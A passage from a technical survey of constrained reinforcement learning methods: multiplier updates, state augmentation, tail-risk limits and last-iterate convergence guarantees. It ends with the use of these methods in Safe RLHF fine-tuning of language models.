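This result holds in the limit, so it does not bound how long the agent may exceed a budget along the way. It also does not cover stopping the updates and keeping the current policy. The theorem also assumes that the cost measured over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost, which is doubtful just after a switch. A variant in the paper's appendix replaces this assumption with a suitable choice of T₀.

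In a run of the three-region problem, the policy in R1 jumped between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy met the requirements, but the agent spent a third of its time in R1 on average. A standard primal-dual method also switched back and forth, but with a long delay. In the run shown, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts of ten steps, but the policy changed only after about 390,000 because the network had to relearn it. The network that took λ as an input switched in the same rollout that λ₁ passed 1.

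A larger test used a square area with four regions, which the agent had to occupy for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. But there was no other reward to maximise, and the requirements took up only half of the agent's time, so the test provides little evidence of how much reward the method gives up.

### Adjusting the multiplier between episodes

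*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also updates a multiplier during deployment. The agent is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. On an unfamiliar task, it improves over several episodes with its weights fixed, by taking their history as input. Its predecessor, Safe AD, learned to do this by imitating recorded learning histories. Safe AD received the remaining budget as an input but had no multiplier.

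The new method, A-Lag, adds a part to the network that predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action. It then changes the action probabilities to

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−λ ĉ(a)),

which makes costly actions less likely. The multiplier λ starts at 0. After each episode, it rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it did not, within a fixed range. Unlike the policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, this one never trains with different values of λ. For a fixed history, raising λ can only lower the predicted cost of the next step, but that action may lead to costly situations later. Kwon and colleagues therefore give no guarantee that the agent meets its budget.

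In all five test environments, A-Lag had a lower average cost than a version of Safe AD trained on the same data. Its final return was also lower in four of them. In CarGoal, a navigation task, the share of episodes over budget fell from 20.7 per cent with Safe AD to 16.4 per cent with A-Lag. In HalfCheetah, it rose from 12.3 to 15.8 per cent, although the average cost fell slightly. The largest change was in Ant, where the share fell from 35.6 to 18.4 per cent and the return fell from 350.9 to 286.4.

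Most of the improvement in Ant was already present with the multiplier λ held at 0, when 21.0 per cent of A-Lag's episodes went over budget. At that setting A-Lag should behave much like Safe AD, because the cost predictor's training signal does not reach the rest of the network. The gap between Safe AD's 35.6 per cent and A-Lag's 21.0 per cent may therefore be mostly chance variation between the three training runs. Switching the multiplier on lowered the share of episodes over budget in all five environments. In Ant, however, it raised the average excess per episode from 1.56 to 2.23, because the episodes that still went over budget did so by more.

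### Limits on single episodes and on the tail

All these multipliers control the average cost. Stricter constraints limit the total cost C of a single episode. An almost-sure constraint requires C to stay at or below a limit b with probability 1, while a chance constraint lets C exceed b with at most a stated probability.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures how bad the worst episodes are. At level α it is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of episodes:

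CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of [ ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / (1 − α) ].

At α = 0.99, a policy that does 0.2 damage in every episode has a CVaR of 0.2. A policy that does 200 damage in one episode out of 1,000, and none in the rest, has the same average damage but a CVaR of 20, because damage averages 20 over the worst 10 of every 1,000 episodes.

To obey limits like these, an agent must track the cost it has already accumulated. Suppose a robot's total cost must not exceed 4, and it reaches a crossing with a cost of either 1 or 3, depending on chance. The direct path from there adds 3 and a detour adds 1. The robot can take the direct path if its cost so far is 1, but must take the detour if it is 3. A policy based only on the robot's position cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to take the detour every time.

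Adding the accumulated cost to the state solves this. It also turns a CVaR limit back into a limit on an expected cost, since for a fixed ν the program can count only the cost above ν. An outer loop can then search over both ν and λ. Chow and co-authors combined a larger state with a multiplier in this way in 2017.

### Making the remaining budget part of the state

For almost-sure constraints, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget z to the state instead of using a multiplier. Without discounting, z starts at b and falls by the cost of each step. The agent receives its normal reward while z ≥ 0 and a penalty of −n at every step once z is negative. Because costs are never negative, z stays negative once it falls below zero.

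The result is an ordinary MDP with one more state variable, which any solver can handle without an outer loop. If n were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite value would also be optimal under the almost-sure constraint. For finite n, the theory shows only that the optimal values converge to the right ones as n grows. In practice, n cannot be too large. On a double-pendulum task with a limit of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again.

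On a simpler pendulum task with a limit of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC (soft actor-critic) kept every test episode within the limit, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some episodes. Each method had five trained policies, each tested for 100 episodes. Even 500 independent episodes without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of 0.6 per cent, so such a test cannot confirm safety with probability 1.

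The average can also mislead on the double pendulum, where CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. On harder Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 20, Sauté TRPO exceeded the limit in only a few episodes, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian did so regularly. Those two methods got higher average rewards because Sauté TRPO gave up task reward in some episodes to stay safe.

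One policy can work for many limits, since the limit is the starting value of z. On the double pendulum, policies trained on limits drawn at random between 5 and 100 worked at limits of 40 and 80. Policies trained only at a limit of 60 performed similarly, but exceeded those limits in some episodes.

A larger problem is that tracking the remaining budget multiplies the number of states. With 1,000 original states and 50 budget levels, a table needs 50,000 entries for each action, and a second budget with 50 levels raises this to 2.5 million. A neural network can generalize across levels, but Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method may need fewer samples. They did not test several constraints at once, and their method does not prevent violations during training.

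### Starting with a stricter limit

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues designed their next method, Simmer, to reduce those violations. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), they start training with a strict limit and gradually raise it to the real one, because they had noticed that lower limits led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. Either a proportional-integral controller or a small Q-learning program adjusts the limit in response to measured costs. The ADRC controller's target instead starts above the budget and falls to it.

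On a pendulum task with an almost-sure constraint, both versions of Simmer reduced the number of training episodes that exceeded the limit. On six Safety Gym tasks with an expected budget, the researchers combined PID control with a fixed schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Compared with PID control alone, returns were similar and costs during training were generally lower. The researchers acknowledge that this takes more samples, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. An initial burst of violations also remained.

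Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget is often critical for expected constraints too. When reward and cost have the same discount, this cannot be strictly true, because the linear programme for CMDPs shows that some policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal. Knowing the remaining budget can still make learning easier. With the same settings on the pendulum, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging without this information, but with it the average cost almost never exceeded the limit.

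### Penalising only the episodes that overspend

Sauté RL's penalty is the same however far the agent overspends. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, instead make it depend on the cost. Their agent tracks its spending, and an episode with reward R and cost C is worth

R if C ≤ b, and R − λC if C > b.

The program can apply this penalty step by step. At the step where the accumulated cost exceeds the limit b, it subtracts λ times the accumulated cost from the reward, and after that it subtracts λ times each new cost. A Lagrangian method would subtract λC from the return of every episode, including those within the limit.

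Jiang and colleagues give an example with three routes and a budget of 4 for expected cost. Two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The agent must give each route a probability of at least 0.1. With an ordinary multiplier, the third route becomes the best when 3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ, or λ > 2.5. With the new penalty, it becomes the best when 3 > 8 − 5λ, or λ > 1. Searching in steps of 0.1, they find safe policies at λ = 2.6 with the ordinary multiplier and λ = 1.1 with the new penalty.

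However, the two methods arrive at the same policy, so the smaller penalty weight does not by itself produce a better one. This policy takes the low-cost route 80 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 3.4 (the paper says 3.8). The best policy within the budget takes that route half of the time, for an expected reward of 5.5 and an expected cost of exactly 4. Both methods miss it because the objective is still linear in the route probabilities, as in the courier's problem.

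A theorem in the paper guarantees that every λ above a threshold gives a policy within the expected budget. Without the minimum probabilities, the threshold in the example is 5, although any λ above 1 works. If some policy always spends exactly b, the formula gives no finite threshold. A large enough ordinary multiplier also gives a policy within budget, provided that some policy's expected spending is below the budget and the solver finds the optimum, though the paper presents this kind of guarantee as an advantage over primal-dual methods.

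The constraint depends on the form of the penalty. An infinite λ gives the almost-sure limit. The earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), shows that a fixed penalty for each overspent episode corresponds to a chance constraint. A penalty of λ(C − b) corresponds to a limit on E[max(0, C − b)]. Both papers call this limit CVaR, but it is the expected excess over the budget. For the policy that does damage of 200 once in 1,000 episodes, the expected excess over 0.2 is about 0.2, whereas the 99 per cent CVaR is 20. In each case λ determines how strict the limit is, so a designer who wants a particular limit still has to search for the weight.

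The main algorithm, Safe SAC, also rules out actions whose predicted total cost exceeds the limit. On an 8 × 8 grid with a limit of 2, it stayed within the limit after 1,000 episodes, while an earlier method based on Lyapunov functions got a higher reward but had more than twice the permitted cost. On the PointGoal and CarGoal tasks with a limit of 15, Safe SAC had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. CPO got a similar reward but exceeded the limit.

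These robot tests do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the method was compared only with CPO, FOCOPS and CUP, another constrained policy-update method, and not with a version of SAC that used an ordinary multiplier. The program never raises λ and lowers it by 5 per cent when recent episodes have all stayed below the limit, so the designer must start with a large enough value. According to the 2023 version, this value and its lower bound may need tuning for each environment.

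### Searching for a target instead of a weight

The epigraph form avoids choosing a weight on cost. It fixes a target v for the reward and asks how close a policy can come to meeting the target and the budget together:

Δ(v) = min over π of max( v − J_r(π), J_c(π) − b ).

If Δ(v) is zero or less, some policy earns at least v within the budget. An outer loop searches for the largest such v. ApproPO similarly searches over reward levels, but it measures distance to a target set and returns a mixture of policies.

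For the courier, the two shortfalls are v − 6 − 4p and 0.5p − 0.2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = (v − 5.8) / 4.5, which gives Δ(v) = (v − 7.6) / 9. The target of 7 is therefore possible, but 8 is not. At v = 7.6, only p = 0.4 works, so the solver has to return the random policy itself.

At λ = 8, the courier's gradients for reward and weighted damage cancel for every p, including unsafe values. The epigraph form can help because it uses only the gradient of the larger shortfall. With v = 7.6, a courier who always takes the short route is over budget, so the update reduces damage. A courier who always takes the long route falls short of the target, so the update increases reward. At this particular target, the steps are the same as CRPO's, and they must shrink for the policy to settle.

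In 2023, So and Fan applied the epigraph form to robots that must reach a goal region and stay there without entering an unsafe state. Their policy takes the target cost as an input, so one network serves every target. They trained it with PPO on tasks as large as controlling a simulated F-16 fighter with 17 state variables, and reported more stable training than with methods that adjust a policy and a multiplier against each other.

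Conflicting gradients are a more serious problem when the agent does not know which of several environments it is in and must plan for the worst. Suppose the short route earns 10 and causes 0.5 damage in one city, and earns 8 and causes 0.3 damage in another. The courier can count only on a reward of 8 and must allow for damage of 0.5. At λ = 8, the weighted objective is then 8 − 8 × 0.5 = 4. But the route's weighted reward is 6 in the first city and 5.6 in the second, so 4 is not its value in either city. The usual results showing that policy gradients find the best policy therefore no longer apply to the weighted objective.

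Kitamura and co-authors showed in 2024 that when the model is uncertain, the gradients of reward and cost can cancel at a policy that is not optimal and trap the solver there. The epigraph form avoids this by following the gradient of either the worst-case reward or the worst-case cost, instead of their sum. They proved that a bisection search over the target, with policy gradients inside it, finds a policy within ε of optimal. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

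The multiplier still affects how accurately the program must measure each shortfall. Since the courier's Δ(v) has a slope of 1/9, an error of 0.01 in Δ moves the estimated best reward by 0.09. Near the optimum of an ordinary CMDP, the error in the estimated reward is 1 + λ* times the error in Δ, so problems with a large multiplier remain hard to solve accurately.

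## From averaged policies to one final policy, 2022 to 2026

Most guarantees for multiplier methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, but most users deploy only the last policy. For the courier, whose multiplier keeps cycling around 8, the last policy is either the unsafe short route or the low-reward long route, depending on when training stops. Theorists have therefore looked for methods with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy is nearly optimal and nearly within budget.

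### What is wrong with mixtures

Lu and colleagues first object that a mixture needs too much memory. A thousand copies of a network with ten million parameters take up about 40 gigabytes. When there is one budget, though, a small linear programme can reduce the mixture to two policies. Their second objection, that a single policy in the mixture may be far over budget, is harder to answer, because even the courier's smallest mixture contains "always short".

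Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that averaging the parameters of the stored policies does not help either. Suppose the courier's policy has one parameter θ and takes the short route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The courier almost always takes the short route when θ is 10 and almost never when θ is −10. Weighting these values by 0.4 and 0.6 gives θ = −2, so the courier takes the short route only 12 per cent of the time. The values 20 and −5 produce almost the same two policies, but their average with the same weights is 5, so the courier takes the short route 99 per cent of the time.

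Strong violation is measured so that cautious episodes don't offset harmful ones. A bound on it isn't enough by itself because, as Tran and colleagues note, it covers the mixture of all episodes' policies but not the last policy.

### Breaking the tie with entropy

The usual way to break the courier's tie at λ = 8 is to pay the agent a little for acting randomly. The solver then maximises

J_r(π) + τH(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b),

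where H(π) = E[ Σ γ^t (−log π(a_t | s_t)) ] is the policy's discounted entropy and τ > 0 is its weight. For a fixed λ this is still an unconstrained problem, and solvers such as soft actor-critic already use an entropy term.

In a problem with a table of states, the new objective has exactly one best policy. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the action's value under the weighted reward, including future entropy. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, show what follows for the dual function D_τ. Since the best policy π_λ is unique, the dual function has no kinks, and its slope is the budget slack:

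D_τ′(λ) = b − J_c(π_λ).

At a minimum with λ > 0 this slope is zero, so the solver's own policy spends exactly the budget.

For the courier, the best probability of taking the short route is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 0.5λ)/τ)).

Setting p = 0.4 gives λ = 8 + 0.81τ. At that multiplier, the solver returns the correct random policy without a mixture. The table shows the earlier subgradient run repeated with τ = 1 and the same starting value (0.5) and step size (10).

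| Round | λ | Probability of short route | Damage minus budget | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | +0.289 | 3.39 |
| 2 | 3.39 | 0.91 | +0.255 | 5.93 |
| 3 | 5.93 | 0.74 | +0.169 | 7.62 |
| 4 | 7.62 | 0.55 | +0.074 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 8.36 | 0.46 | +0.028 | 8.63 |
| 6 | 8.63 | 0.42 | +0.011 | 8.74 |

Without entropy, this run cycled forever. Now λ approaches 8.81, and the remaining distance shrinks by about 60 per cent per round.

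One drawback of entropy is that it biases the solution, because the agent also acts randomly where it shouldn't. If the courier's budget were 0.6, the short route would always be allowed, but with τ = 1 the courier would still take the long route 2 per cent of the time. In general, the loss of reward is at most τ log A / (1 − γ), where A is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 139τ, so keeping the loss below 1 (out of a possible 100) may require a τ of about 0.007.

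A small τ reduces the bias but makes the policy very sensitive to λ. At τ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the courier's multiplier changes p by about 0.12. The dual function also bends more sharply, so the outer loop needs smaller steps. Even at τ = 0.1, a step size of 10 makes λ oscillate again.

### Faster outer loops

Ying and colleagues apply Nesterov's accelerated gradient method to the smooth dual function, extrapolating along the most recent change in λ before each step. Their inner solver is the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to its effect on the action probabilities. After the outer loop ends, the solver runs once more with the final λ and returns a single policy.

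A rough calculation gives the number of rounds needed for a final error of ε in reward and cost. The entropy weight τ must be proportional to ε to keep the bias small. If the dual function is Δ above its minimum, the policy's error is on the order of √(Δ/τ), so Δ must be about ε³. After T rounds of ordinary gradient descent, Δ is proportional to 1/(τT), so reaching ε³ takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds. With acceleration, Δ is proportional to 1/(τT²), and about 1/ε² rounds are enough. Each round needs only a logarithmic number of solver steps, because the natural policy gradient converges quickly on entropy-regularized problems.

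With a single budget, bisection is much faster, and the total number of solver steps grows only as log²(1/ε). Beutler and Ross needed a second policy after such a search, and a biased coin to choose between the two, but with entropy one policy is enough.

A cutting-plane method extends bisection to several multipliers. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) uses one that Vaidya published in 1989. The method keeps a region that contains the best multipliers and solves the weighted problem at a central point. The slope of the dual function at that point defines a plane through the region, and the best multipliers cannot lie on the side where the function rises. The method discards most of that side and moves to the new centre. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints and logarithmically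 with 1/ε.

The bound also divides by a constant ζ of about 10⁻⁷. Gladin and colleagues estimate that their method beats earlier bounds once ε is below about ζ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.00001, but they say much larger values of ζ usually work in practice.

*Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier accelerated method that also accepts any suitable solver. According to Gladin and colleagues, though, recovering its final policy requires calculating how often the agent takes every action in every state, which is impossible with continuous states.

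The coverage assumption in the proof by Ying and colleagues requires every policy to spend at least a share d of its discounted time in every state. Starting episodes in every state with positive probability ensures this, but a robot that always starts from the same place may never reach some states. Even when the assumption holds, d cannot exceed 0.001 in a problem with 1,000 states, and the bound on the dual function's curvature is proportional to 1/d. Gladin and colleagues assume instead that the starting state's influence on the process fades at a steady rate under each regularised optimal policy.

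### Damping a primal-dual method

All these methods solve each weighted problem almost completely. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, update the policy and the multiplier together, and add a regulariser to each. The policy gets an entropy bonus, and the multiplier shrinks slightly at every step:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_c(π) − b)).

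The spring model from the PID work shows how entropy stops the swings. For the courier, the equation without friction becomes

p̈ + [τ / (p(1 − p))] ṗ + 0.25K_I (p − 0.4) = 0.

The bracket is at least 4τ, so p converges to 0.4. Shrinking the multiplier adds more damping but shifts the limit, because λ now stops changing when J_c(π) − b = μλ. With μ = 0.01 and a multiplier near 8, the courier ends about 0.08 over budget, so a smaller target error requires a smaller μ.

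Ding and colleagues' second method is an optimistic gradient method. In its simplest form, each step uses an estimate of the next gradient, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Adding up the resulting changes in λ gives the usual running total of violations plus a term for the latest violation, which is the proportional term of a PID controller. This optimism is unrelated to the optimistic cost estimates that agents use for exploration. *ReLOAD* uses the same idea to stabilise its last policy, but its theorem gives no convergence rate.

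The regularised method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps. The optimistic method needs only a logarithmic number, but its bound contains constants that could be arbitrarily large. The damped algorithm that Müller and colleagues published in 2024 handles several constraints without a coverage assumption. With a known model and fixed-length episodes, its guarantee for the last policy requires on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ steps.

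### Dual descent without coverage

In October 2026, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, returned to dual descent and removed the coverage assumption. With costs in place of their "at least" constraints, their algorithm is:

```
START    set λ = 0 and choose an initial policy π
REPEAT   T times:
  SOLVE    take K solver steps from π on r − λc, with entropy weight τ
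  MEASURE  calculate J_c(π)
  ADJUST   λ ← (1 − βμ)λ + β(J_c(π) − b), kept between 0 and a cap
FINISH   take J solver steps on r − λc for the last λ
         and return the resulting policy
```

The SOLVE line can use any solver for entropy-regularized problems, although the theorems use the natural policy gradient. If μ is zero, the last step uses the average of all the multipliers, which doesn't require storing any policies. The theoretical cap on λ is about 2 / ((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the slack of some safe policy, so the designer needs a lower bound on that slack.

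The proof avoids a coverage assumption by comparing policies differently. Ying and colleagues infer that two policies are similar because their objective values are close, which gives no information about states the agent rarely visits. Lu and colleagues instead use the formula for the best policy. A change in λ changes each action's value by a limited amount, so it also changes the logarithm of each action's probability by a limited amount in every state, whether or not the agent visits it.

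Plain gradient descent then takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ solver steps, ignoring logarithms. Shrinking the multiplier makes errors from early rounds fade instead of accumulating, and it reduces the step count to order 1/ε², which matches the accelerated rate of Ying and colleagues with a simpler update.

These two results require accurate inner solves. If the solver falls short of the best objective value by e, the measured cost can be wrong by up to

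√(2e/τ) / (1 − γ)^1.5

with one constraint. For γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, a shortfall of only 0.0001 allows an error of about 4.5, when the highest possible cost is 10. This is a worst case, but it suggests why a small entropy weight demands a good solver.

The table compares guarantees for tabular problems, mostly following Lu and colleagues. The fourth column gives the number of policy gradient evaluations, ignoring constants. It also ignores logarithmic factors, except where the whole rate is logarithmic.

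| Method | Inner solve | Constraints | Evaluations | Coverage assumed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | Full | Several | 1/ε² | Yes | Accurate solves |
| Ying and colleagues, bisection | Full | One | log²(1/ε) | Yes | Accurate solves |
| Gladin and colleagues | Full | Several | log²(1/ε) | A related condition | Very large constant |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Full | Several | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Accurate solves |
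| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One step | One | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Restricted action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | One step | One | log(1/ε) | Yes | Possibly unbounded constants |
| *ReLOAD* | One step | Several | No rate | No | No rate |
| Müller and colleagues | One step | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | No | Fixed-length episodes |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | Full | Several | 1/ε² | No | Accurate solves |
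| Lu and colleagues, primal-dual | One step | Several | 1/ε³·⁵ | No | Accurate first and last solves |

### How fully to solve each problem

The last two rows are versions of the same algorithm with different values of K. At the largest permitted step size, one natural policy gradient step calculates the current policy's action values Q and replaces the policy with one proportional to exp(Q/τ). Each step multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error to 1 per cent of its initial value can therefore take about 460 steps, and a full solve repeats these steps for every multiplier.

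Much of that work is unnecessary. If λ changes only slightly between rounds, the best policy also changes only slightly, so the solver can start from the previous policy. Lu and colleagues first prove that one solver step per round is enough to track the best policy as it changes, using about 1/ε⁵ evaluations in total.

They then improve this by showing that the solver speeds up near the best policy. Let L be the largest error in the logarithm of any action probability. A policy that is slightly wrong loses an amount of reward proportional to L², so the action values calculated from it are also wrong by about L². The next policy is calculated from these values, so its error is also about L². After K steps, the error is proportional to L raised to the power 2^K.

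The rest of the argument balances this error against the speed of the multiplier. A multiplier step of size β moves the log-probabilities of the target policy by about β/τ, and K solver steps reduce the resulting error to about (β/τ)^n. Its effect on the final reward and cost is larger by a factor of 1/(τμ). With τ and μ both equal to ε, keeping that effect below ε requires

(β/ε)^n = ε³, so β = ε^(1 + 3/n).

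The multiplier needs on the order of 1/(βμ) rounds to converge, or 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) in terms of ε. This is 1/ε³·⁵ for K = 1 and approaches the 1/ε² of full solves as K grows.

The next table gives the values of these formulas at ε = 0.01, again without constants or logarithms. The last column is the number of rounds times K.

| Solver steps per round, K | Exponent of 1/ε | Multiplier step β | Total solver steps |
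|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.00001 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.0003 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 0.0018 | 170,000 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 0.0042 | 95,000 |
| 6 | 2.05 | 0.0081 | 74,000 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 0.0095 | 84,000 |

By this estimate, taking a few solver steps per multiplier update is much better than taking one (K = 1), because the multiplier can then move faster. Beyond about six steps, the extra accuracy no longer justifies the extra computation. These estimates are upper bounds, so K = 1 may not be slow in practice.

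Errors shrink by squaring only once L is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The algorithm therefore has to solve the first weighted problem accurately, which takes a logarithmic number of extra steps. It must also solve the final problem accurately, but it can leave the ones in between partly solved.

Lu and colleagues tested the single-step version. In their first problem, the agent chooses between two actions. Only one earns any reward, but the agent must choose the other at least 70 per cent of the time. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating over 1,000 rounds, while the new method settled. With a μ of 0.01, the new method should fall about one percentage point short of the requirement, according to the formula for the shrinking multiplier.

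The other tests used the cliff grid from the augmented Lagrangian experiments and a treasure hunt with 25 states. In the treasure hunt, the agent moves down one row at a time towards a treasure and must almost never hit a landmine. The new method converged faster on both tests than the five others, which included *ReLOAD*, the augmented Lagrangian method and accelerated dual descent, and it did not oscillate. The researchers tried four settings of their own method and up to 75 settings of some of the others, then chose each method's best result among those that met the constraint to within 0.001.

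Every episode in these tests started from a state chosen uniformly at random, so the coverage assumption held, and the tests do not show what removing it gains in practice. They also used exact action values from a known model and did not compare different values of K.

### When the agent must learn from episodes

An agent that learns from experience has only estimates of its costs and action values. In September 2026, Tran and colleagues published a framework for this case that separates the optimisation from the statistics. They measure the distance Φ from the current policy and multiplier to the solution of the regularised problem. Each update multiplies this distance by 1 − ητ, where η is the step size, and adds three errors, which come from taking finite steps, estimating values, and fitting the new policy. The same proof works for any estimator with a known error bound.

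The final loss of reward is at most on the order of √Φ + τ. To keep the error near ε, with τ proportional to ε, the distance Φ must be about ε². If the agent collects fresh episodes for every update, the theory requires about 1/ε¹⁰ episodes in total. If it keeps all its old data and adds one episode per update, about 1/ε⁶ are enough. Halving the error then multiplies the number of episodes by 64 instead of 1,024.

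The comparable result for Müller and colleagues' algorithm is 1/ε¹⁴. Most of the improvement comes from the cap on the multiplier. In Müller and colleagues' proof, the cap rises as ε falls, so τ must be about ε². Tran and colleagues show that a fixed cap suffices, so τ can be about ε. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* also reaches 1/ε⁶, but its method needs a table of states and an explicit model of the transitions. The best known lower bound is 1/ε².

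The framework applies to large problems if rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features, and it extends to more general value functions under further assumptions. However, the constants are far too large to be practical. In the linear case with an exactly fitted policy, the bound for reused data contains the sixteenth power of the episode length, which is 10¹⁶ for ten-step episodes.

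In a small simulated problem, the regularised method oscillated much less over 15,000 updates than the same method without regularisation. Tran and colleagues did not compare it with any other algorithm, so the test is evidence that regularisation reduces oscillation, but not that the method is better than other last-policy methods.

### From tables to neural networks

The October results extend as far as log-linear policies, which rely on fixed features. Lu and colleagues keep the 1/ε³·⁵ rate if the features can represent the action values to within an error of order ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, that error is 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻¹⁶ for their augmented Lagrangian method. They fit the values on a small set of state-action pairs chosen in advance, at most 210 for 20 features. Fitting only on pairs that the current policy visits would have required another coverage assumption.

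Montenegro and co-authors in 2024 and Mondal and Aggarwal in 2026 also proved last-policy results, for more general policies. These proofs assume, among other things, that every change in the parameters changes the policy. Lu and colleagues note that log-linear policies violate this condition. Many ordinary networks seem to violate it too, since adding the same number to every action's score changes the parameters but not the probabilities. Tran and colleagues leave neural-network policies to future work.

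For neural networks, there are therefore experiments but no guarantee that covers normal practice. Apart from the robot tests of the augmented Lagrangian method, the main experiment is by Gladin and colleagues, who trained a network to swing up a two-link pendulum under two constraints. Over ten runs, their cutting-plane method earned more total reward than Li and colleagues' accelerated method and took about as long. It also converged faster in a version with discounted rewards and costs. The cutting-plane method used 40 policy steps for each change of the multipliers, while the accelerated method did best with one. The best number of policy steps therefore seems to depend also on how the multipliers are updated.

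## Fine-tuning language models under constraints, 2023 to 2026

Researchers began using the outer loop, which adjusts the multiplier, on language models in 2023. No simulator measures the harm in a model's text, so a second network has to estimate it, and the limit on harm is only as reliable as those estimates. But the usual training objective already includes a KL penalty. Like an entropy bonus, this penalty gives each weighted problem a single best policy, which makes the right multiplier much easier to find.

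### A harm limit on learned rewards

A language model is a policy that responds to a prompt x with a text y. Developers often fine-tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start from a reference model π_ref that has already learned from examples of good responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model r(x, y) learns to predict their choices. It usually assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₀ with probability

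σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 1 in reward then means a 73 per cent chance of being the preferred response. An algorithm such as PPO fine-tunes the model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty discourages responses unlike those the reward model learned from, which it may misjudge. If a whole response counts as one action, each prompt is a one-step episode, like the courier's choice of route.

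A single reward makes it hard to balance helpfulness against harm. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. The constrained version therefore adds a learned cost c(x, y) and requires its average to stay within a budget b.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses on each quality. For example, a detailed answer to someone asking how to become a serial killer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

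The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which y_w is more harmful than y_l, its training loss is

−log σ(c(y_w) − c(y_l)) − log σ(s_w c(y_w)) − log σ(s_l c(y_l)),

where s is 1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. When Dai and colleagues used the raw score of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, training reduced harm much less.

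"Safe RLHF" (2023) starts from the requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero, but replaces it with a limit on the average cost, which reinforcement learning can handle more easily. Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. A limit of zero therefore does not determine what share of responses may be harmful. A designer can set the limit below zero to be stricter.

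Safe RLHF then fine-tunes the language model with PPO-Lagrangian. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses a similar loop for models that also take images. It measures cost with a moving average, divides the objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and updates the logarithm of λ to keep λ positive.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of fine-tuning on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. In each round they collected three to six responses per prompt, had workers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model again. From the second round on, they also looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set.

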